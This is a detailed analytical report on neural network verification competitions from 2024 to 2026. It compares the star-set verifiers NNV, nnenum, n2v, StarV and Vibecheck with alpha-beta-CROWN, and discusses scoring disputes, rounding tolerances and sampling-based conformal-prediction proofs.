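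In 2024 NeVer2 supported only plain feed-forward ReLU networks and entered four benchmarks. It still solved 848 instances, more than NNV solved across nine benchmarks. NeVer2 solved 161 instances on ACAS Xu and 627 on safenlp, while NNV solved 97 and 331. NNV did better only on cora, a set of image classifiers with short time limits, where it solved 62 instances and NeVer2 solved 28.

NeVer2's full score on tllverifybench looks doubtful. The results list 23 proofs and 9 violations for it, while alpha-beta-CROWN, PyRAT and CORA each had 15 proofs and 17 violations. At least eight of NeVer2's proofs therefore conflict with violations that other tools reported, yet the organisers deducted nothing and did not explain why in their report. Eight penalties would have reduced NeVer2's score on that benchmark to zero and put it behind CORA even in the original ranking.

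### 2025: more benchmarks for NNV

The regular track grew to 16 benchmarks in 2025. Neither Marabou nor NeVer2 took part. The table gives the number of instances each tool solved under the organisers' exact check of counterexamples, with a dash where a tool has no result.

| Benchmark | What the networks do | NNV 2024 | NNV 2025 | nnenum 2025 | alpha-beta-CROWN 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 97 | 110 | 186 | 186 |
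| cersyve | Certify the safety of control systems | – | 3 | – | 12 |
| cgan | Generate images | 17 | 16 | 17 | 21 |
| cifar100 | Sort photographs into 100 classes | – | 190 | – | 129 |
| collins_rul_cnn | Predict wear in aircraft parts | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| cora | Classify digits and small photographs | 62 | 76 | 23 | 153 |
| dist_shift | Classify distorted digits | 56 | 54 | – | 72 |
| linearizenn | Steer a taxiing aircraft | – | 41 | 60 | 60 |
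| malbeware | Classify malware | – | 53 | 137 | 150 |
| metaroom | Recognise indoor scenes | 92 | 95 | 51 | 99 |
| nn4sys | Index databases and estimate query sizes | – | 17 | 22 | 194 |
| safenlp | Classify sentences | 331 | 348 | 976 | 1,080 |
| sat_relu | Encode logic puzzles | – | 18 | 44 | 100 |
| soundnessbench | Hide known counterexamples | – | – | – | 50 |
| tinyimagenet | Sort photographs into 200 classes | 2 | 1 | – | 175 |
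| tllverifybench | Compute random functions of two inputs | 17 | 17 | 18 | 32 |

With exact checking, NNV came fifth with 796.4 points and nnenum sixth with 740.3, behind alpha-beta-CROWN (1,566.9), NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA. NNV finished ahead of nnenum because it entered more benchmarks. On the 11 that both tools entered, nnenum scored 740 points and NNV 596. NNV earned another 201 points on the four that nnenum skipped, and half of those points came from cifar100.

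NNV's cifar100 result is very unlike the rest of its record. NNV had no result on that benchmark in 2024, but in 2025 it was credited with 190 proofs out of 200 instances, compared with 100 for alpha-beta-CROWN. Yet on tinyimagenet, which uses a similar type of network, NNV proved no instances.

### The tolerance dispute

While preparing the results, the organisers found that some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another, because of rounding. They therefore published two rankings. One required a counterexample to break the property with no tolerance when they re-ran it, and the other allowed it to miss by up to one millionth. Wu (2025) told the participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the rankings differed only in the order of fifth and sixth place.

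With the tolerance, nnenum had 740.8 points and NNV had 697.3. All 19 of NNV's wrong answers were in cifar100, according to the benchmark results in the report by Kaulen and colleagues. NNV kept 171 proofs there, worth 1,710 points, but lost 2,850 points in penalties, so its score on that benchmark fell from 100 to zero. None of its other answers changed.

Even under the exact check, alpha-beta-CROWN kept its credit for all 29 violations on cifar100. Together with the 190 proofs, that makes 219 credited answers on a benchmark of 200 instances, so the exact ranking must have rewarded both tools for opposite answers on at least 19 of them. A near miss apparently still earned points for the tool that found it but did not count against a competitor's proof. The organisers later adopted a similar compromise for 2026.

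soundnessbench gives a good indication of which check was closer to the truth, because its designers built a counterexample into every instance. Any proof there is wrong. Under the exact check, NeuralSAT got credit for 12 proofs and CORA for 18. With the tolerance, all 30 became errors. This does not establish that each of NNV's 19 proofs was false, since a tolerance can also admit a counterexample that narrowly fails. But it makes it hard to treat the exact ranking as the more reliable one.

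### Conformal prediction

In 2025, NNV's team added a method called conformal prediction, which estimates a network's outputs from samples. According to veriVITAL's *Conformal Prediction Setup*, it works in four steps:

1. Sample inputs from the allowed set and run the network on them.
2. Train a simpler model, either linear or a small ReLU network, to imitate the network on that set.
3. Measure the simpler model's errors on samples and use them to build a region that should contain nearly all of the real network's outputs.
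4. Check whether that region avoids the forbidden outputs.

The default settings are 99% coverage and 99% confidence. Roughly, this means that the sampling procedure has at least a 99% chance of producing a region that contains the outputs of at least 99% of inputs drawn the same way.

This method scales well because the number of random inputs it needs doesn't depend on how many neurons the network has. In a simple version of the calculation, the simpler model is already trained, and the verifier draws N new random inputs and widens the region just enough to cover the largest error among them. The chance that the region covers less than 99% of inputs is then at most 0.99^N, which falls below 1% when N reaches 459. The verifier runs the network on these inputs instead of following a star through every layer.

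In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), Hashemi and Sasaki, both on NNV's 2025 team, apply the same kind of guarantee to networks that label every pixel of an image, including street scenes and medical scans. They aim to make the guarantees less conservative, since earlier probabilistic methods gave regions too wide to be useful on such large outputs.

A probabilistic guarantee can be useful where no exact method finishes, but the competition does not accept "probably true" as an answer. A tool that relies on such a guarantee must answer either "proved" or "unknown", and "proved" could be wrong because counterexamples to image classifiers may occupy far less than 1% of the input set.

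The competition report does not name the benchmarks on which NNV used conformal prediction, only that this was the one part of NNV that ran on a graphics processor. The results suggest that NNV used it on cifar100 and on yolo, an object-detection benchmark in the extended track. These were the only image benchmarks on which NNV reported no violations and proved more instances than alpha-beta-CROWN, the strongest verifier in the competition. On yolo, NNV got credit for 71 proofs out of 72 instances and alpha-beta-CROWN for 61. No competitor found a violation in yolo, so NNV received no penalties there.

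If NNV did use the method on cifar100, that would explain the 19 errors better than rounding does. Rounding explains why the organisers treated the counterexamples differently, but not why NNV suddenly succeeded on a benchmark where it had no result a year earlier. The benchmark's designers also say that they deliberately kept counterexamples in about 18% of the instances. That would be about 36 out of 200, in which case at least 26 of NNV's 190 proofs were false, more than the organisers penalised. Kaulen and colleagues do not diagnose the errors, so this explanation is an inference.

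SobolBox, a new entrant from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, had a similar problem on a larger scale. It estimates a network's extreme outputs by sampling and local optimisation, and its proofs are, in its own description, "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers counted 55 wrong answers for it under the exact check and 437 with the tolerance.

Without its cifar100 points, NNV would have finished behind nnenum under either check. In the exact ranking, NNV had the most points on cifar100, so alpha-beta-CROWN scored only 67.9 there, which is the main reason its total fell short of the maximum of 1,600.

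### StarV, from Tran's group in Florida

Tran, now at the University of Florida, continued to develop star methods outside the competition. His group did not enter its 2025 tool, StarV, in 2024 or 2025, but *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, compares it with several entrants. They tested it on the VGG16 image classifier from the 2023 competition. They created their own instances, in which 200 to 3,000 pixels change by a tiny amount, and allowed 12 hours for each.

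StarV stores an ImageStar's basis images in a compressed form that leaves out the zeros, which saves a lot of memory when only a few pixels can change. The table gives the running times for its faster version:

| Pixels changed | StarV | nnenum | NNV | alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 643 s | 744 s | out of memory | timed out |
| 400 | 1,089 s | 1,355 s | out of memory | timed out |
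| 1,000 | 2,512 s | timed out | out of memory | timed out |
| 3,000 | 7,709 s | out of memory | out of memory | timed out |

This is a real improvement over NNV and nnenum on large networks, but the comparison with alpha-beta-CROWN is less convincing. In both 2024 and 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 18 of the competition's VGG16 instances, under time limits averaging at most 20 minutes. In the StarV tests, alpha-beta-CROWN ran on a version of the network with max pooling rewritten as ReLU layers, although it supports max pooling directly. That conversion may have slowed it down, and the tests also used different instances from the competition's.

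StarV can also compute how likely a violation is, by attaching a probability distribution to the star's weights. For one ACAS Xu network that violates its property, StarV computed a probability of about nine in a million, so a guarantee that covers 99% of inputs would not rule out the violation. The computation took 1,287 seconds and used 376,352 output sets. NNV took 13,740 seconds to find all the counterexamples, while nnenum stopped at the first one after 1.6 seconds.

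## The 2026 entries, benchmark by benchmark

Four of the 13 tools in the 2026 edition use star sets: NNV, nnenum and two newcomers, n2v and Vibecheck. Marabou and ERAN did not enter. alpha-beta-CROWN won again, but Vibecheck finished less than 3% behind it. NNV came fifth, n2v eighth and nnenum eleventh. The table gives the regular-track results that Ladner and colleagues report for the tools discussed here. The maximum score was 2,400 points.

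| Place | Tool | Score | Share of the maximum | Proved | Violated | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 98% | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 95% | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 76% | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 72% | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 48% | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 44% | 878 | 898 | 1 |
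| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 41% | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 28% | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 27% | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 20% | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 19% | 204 | 355 | 2 |

NNV solved 1,991 instances, and the organisers marked none of its answers wrong. Its share of the maximum was 44% in 2024 and either 44% or 50% in 2025, depending on the check, so it has roughly kept pace while the regular track doubled in size. nnenum's share fell from 46% in 2025 to 20% in 2026.

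NNV came fourth of the six tools that scored in the extended track, with 271.3 points out of 600. It solved all 39 instances of cctsdb_yolo and found all 50 violations in a benchmark that tests ACAS Xu networks for monotonic behaviour. It had no result on two of the track's six benchmarks.

### NNV against alpha-beta-CROWN

NNV matches the winner on some small networks, solves about half to two thirds as many instances as the winner on image classifiers, and proves nothing on several benchmarks.

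| Group | Benchmark | Instances | NNV: proved + violated | alpha-beta-CROWN: proved + violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small or easy networks | acasxu | 186 | 130 + 47 = 177 | 139 + 47 = 186 |
| | collins_rul_cnn | 62 | 45 + 17 = 62 | 45 + 17 = 62 |
| | linearizenn | 60 | 59 + 1 = 60 | 59 + 1 = 60 |
| Image classifiers | cifar100 | 200 | 93 + 12 = 105 | 127 + 33 = 160 |
| | tinyimagenet | 200 | 80 + 10 = 90 | 139 + 38 = 177 |
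| Violations but no proofs | sat_relu | 100 | 0 + 50 = 50 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| | cora | 180 | 0 + 104 = 104 | 25 + 127 = 152 |
| | lsnc_relu | 80 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 68 + 12 = 80 |

NNV solved every instance of collins_rul_cnn and linearizenn, but this does little to distinguish it from other verifiers, because seven tools solved all of collins_rul_cnn and nine solved all of linearizenn. NNV's tinyimagenet result is more surprising, since it had not proved any instances of that benchmark in 2025.

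The missing proofs have different causes. sat_relu seems to be hard for star sets in general, since nnenum proved 3 of the 50 true properties and n2v proved none. On cora, though, n2v proved 19 instances and nnenum 21, so star sets are good enough for some of them. SuperSimple, which a member of the organising team wrote as a deliberately basic baseline, also proved 21. It searches for a counterexample, computes bounds without splitting, and then stops. NNV's zero on cora therefore looks like a problem with the program or its settings. Time limits on cora average only 30 seconds, which is a disadvantage for a tool that is slow to start.

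lsnc_relu asks whether a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable, and its limits are similarly short. Only alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything there. NNV also found violations but no proofs in cgan and in a new benchmark of image classifiers that are unusually expensive to verify.

NNV has no listed result on vit, yolo, vggnet16, traffic_signs_recognition or soundnessbench. Its team says it entered NNV in the whole regular track, and the organisers omit a tool from a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance. These five benchmarks account for 500 of the 1,250 points that separate NNV from the maximum. NNV probably has no vit result because it can't process the networks. Tumlin and colleagues state that NNV3 does not yet handle attention, the central operation of a transformer, although NNV's documentation lists vision transformers as supported.

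### What the ACAS Xu times show

ACAS Xu is the best benchmark for separating the effect of the star-set method from that of the program that implements it, because NNV and nnenum can both handle its networks and the competition report lists every running time. The times in this table exclude start-up, and the limit was 116 seconds. The property is true in all five instances. A dash means that the tool gave no answer.

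| Instance | NNV | n2v | nnenum | Vibecheck | alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 18.0 s | 2.76 s | 0.02 s | 1.66 s | 0.28 s |
| 1 | 19.3 s | – | 1.35 s | 3.57 s | 1.68 s |
| 43 | 38.0 s | – | 61.5 s | 4.85 s | 2.26 s |
| 92 | – | 38.9 s | 0.84 s | 5.05 s | 1.60 s |
| 65 | – | – | 67.0 s | 18.1 s | 12.9 s |

nnenum ran on 64 virtual processor cores without a GPU, while the other four tools ran on 32 cores with a GPU. NNV uses the GPU only for conformal prediction, its sampling-based method, so its star-set analysis relied on half as many cores as nnenum's.

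On instance 107, NNV took 900 times as long as nnenum, a gap too large to be explained by twice as many cores. NNV took at least 17 seconds on every ACAS Xu instance it proved, even the easy ones. That delay comes from NNV's implementation, since nnenum and n2v also use star sets and don't have it.

NNV was faster than nnenum on instance 43, taking 38 seconds. If about 18 of those seconds were fixed overhead, the analysis took around 20 seconds, a third of nnenum's time. But NNV was faster on only two of the first 45 instances. It also failed to prove nine instances that nnenum proved, including three that took nnenum less than three seconds.

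nnenum was faster than alpha-beta-CROWN on instances 107, 1 and 92, but 27 times slower on instance 43 and five times slower on instance 65. Stars tend to multiply on hard instances, whereas alpha-beta-CROWN can bound many cases at once on its graphics processor. The effects of hardware and method are difficult to separate here, because bound propagation was designed with graphics processors in mind.

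NNV solved 177 instances of this benchmark in 2026, up from 110 in 2025. It proved 44 of the first 45 instances, compared with none of them in 2024. Neither of its standard star methods seems to explain the improvement. When Tumlin and colleagues tested 20 instances of ACAS Xu property 3, the exact method timed out at 900 seconds on nine, and the approximate method left seven undecided. In the competition, NNV proved 40 of the 42 true instances of the same property, each within 32 seconds.

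One possible explanation is that the competition entry splits the input range and runs the approximate method on each piece. The running times fit this, because they rise on instances that are also hard for other splitting tools. But the team's description doesn't mention input splitting, so this is a guess.

### n2v, the Python successor

n2v is the Vanderbilt group's reimplementation of NNV in Python. It works directly with PyTorch, the software in which many researchers build their networks, and it needs no MATLAB licence. It offers exact and approximate star sets, zonotopes and simple boxes, and it solves linear programs in batches with HiGHS, a free solver. Like NNV, it also includes conformal prediction.

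n2v found more violations than NNV, 1,045 against 963, probably because it searches better. NNV's team describes a search over a fixed number of simulated inputs. n2v uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that brings the network closest to breaking the property. In an image with thousands of input values, this works far better than random guessing: n2v found 32 violations in cifar100 and 35 in tinyimagenet, where NNV found 12 and 10.

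It trailed on proofs, with 632 against NNV's 1,028. The table shows the benchmarks where the two differed most:

| Benchmark | Proved by NNV | Proved by n2v |
|---|---|---|
| cifar100 | 93 | 0 |
| safenlp | 254 | 161 |
| tinyimagenet | 80 | 0 |
| malbeware | 119 | 40 |
| acasxu | 130 | 80 |
| relusplitter | 51 | 9 |
| dist_shift | 49 | 64 |
| cora | 0 | 19 |
| vit | 0 | 20 |

The two image classifiers account for 173 of the 396 missing proofs. Most of the gap on ACAS Xu comes from the first 45 instances, where n2v proved none. On safenlp, n2v proved exactly as many instances as SuperSimple, which never splits. These results suggest that n2v got most of its proofs from a single approximate pass and seldom finished an exact analysis in time. Ladner and colleagues don't explain the gap. n2v was in its first year, but the rewrite already did better than the original on dist_shift, cora and vit.

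### nnenum's wrong answers

nnenum got full marks on collins_rul_cnn and linearizenn, and proved all 139 true properties in ACAS Xu. But it had results on only 12 of the 24 benchmarks, and the organisers marked 58 of its answers wrong, after two in 2024. Of these, 54 were in safenlp, two in malbeware, and one each in acasxu and cersyve.

On safenlp, nnenum earned 8,410 points for 841 correct answers and lost 8,100 in penalties. That left 310 points and cut its benchmark score from 77.9 to 2.9. Skipping half the benchmarks lowered its overall score much more than penalties did. Without any penalties, it would have had about 617 points overall and still placed eleventh. Its team had reduced the memory that convolutions need and added some support for residual networks, but nnenum still had no result on vggnet16, where it had solved 14 instances in 2023.

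The report counts false proofs together with violations that lack a valid counterexample, so it doesn't show which kind of error nnenum made. Invalid counterexamples seem more likely, because NeuralSAT had 86 wrong answers on the same benchmark and the organisers tightened the check on a counterexample's input in 2026. An input that rounding pushes just outside the allowed range would fail that check.

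### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who also work on nnenum, built Vibecheck in two months. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly with the Opus 4.8 model. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI model writes the code. Vibecheck came second in both tracks and gave no wrong answers. It scored 100 on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks and scored higher than alpha-beta-CROWN on tinyimagenet and soundnessbench.

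This result can't be credited to star sets alone, because Vibecheck combines them with bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming, adjustable ReLU bounds of the kind that alpha-beta-CROWN uses, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. The competition report doesn't state how much each technique contributed. On ACAS Xu, Vibecheck took little more than a second longer on instance 43 than on instance 1, while nnenum took a full minute longer, which suggests that branch and bound matters most on hard instances.

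Vibecheck and nnenum both use star sets and share some developers, but Vibecheck scored more than four times as many points, which shows how much the rest of a verifier matters. Vibecheck was also the only star-set tool with a result on vggnet16, where it proved 16 of 18 instances.

### How the organisers check answers

After the previous year's dispute over rounding, the organisers settled on one version of the reference software for checking counterexamples. They also decided to allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output but none on the input. A counterexample that is valid only within that tolerance earns points, but other tools can't lose points because of it.

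The reasoning is that a property can be true as written and false once its limits are slightly looser, so a correct proof should not lose points to a counterexample that works only under the looser limits. A real counterexample close to the limit can also fail in the reference software because of rounding, and the tool that found it should not lose 150 points for that. As in the exact ranking of 2025, opposite answers to the same instance can both score, so NNV would have avoided a penalty for its 19 disputed proofs under this rule as well.

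The competition has no comparable check for proofs. It accepts a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a tool may be unsound even if none of its proofs were marked wrong.

On the vit benchmark, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances and scored 100, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 and scored 61.5. ACT's results may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all instances with counterexamples and warn that it may fail to expose unsound tools. Marabou's 200 reported proofs on vit in 2023 turned out to be unreliable.

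SobolBox is an even clearer case, because its author says its proofs are unsound. It still got credit for 204 proofs and full marks on linearizenn and tllverifybench. Its answers on those two benchmarks are very probably correct, since several other tools gave the same ones, but SobolBox did not prove them.

There is some evidence that NNV is reliable. On the benchmarks where NNV has results, alpha-beta-CROWN found at least 138 more violations than NNV did. If NNV had answered "proved" on any of those instances, it would have lost 150 points when another tool produced an exact counterexample. However, NNV has no result on soundnessbench, the benchmark designed to catch false proofs. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require tools to produce proofs that can be checked independently.

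### Did NNV use conformal prediction on the image classifiers?

Conformal prediction gives only probabilistic guarantees. When Tumlin and colleagues tested it on three yolo instances, they drew 9,230 calibration samples for each, enough for 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence. The method returned "proved" on all three, taking 111 to 132 seconds per instance.

There are reasons for suspicion. NNV's team still lists the method as part of its 2026 entry and chose a machine with a graphics processor, which no other part of NNV uses. The team also does not explain how NNV went from no proofs on tinyimagenet to 80 in a year. NNV's competition page, written before the event, mentions only random search, approximate stars and a choice of linear-program solvers.

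Still, the results look quite different from those of 2025, when NNV claimed 190 proofs on cifar100 and at least 19 of them conflicted with reported counterexamples. In 2026 it claimed 93. Other tools found counterexamples for 33 instances, and NNV appears to have answered only 12 of those, all as violations. PyRAT proved 88 instances, and Bright, a new branch-and-bound tool from the University of Kent, proved 89. NNV also tended to fail on the instances where other tools needed more time. A sampling method should have little trouble with an instance that is hard only because it takes a lot of splitting.

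The yolo results suggest the same. NNV got credit for 71 yolo proofs in 2025, probably through conformal prediction, and has no results in 2026, although the average time limit was 300 seconds. The simplest explanation is that the team stopped using the method on these benchmarks, or at least stopped reporting its answers as proofs. The published results don't record which method produced each answer, so some of the 173 image-classifier proofs may be only probabilistic.
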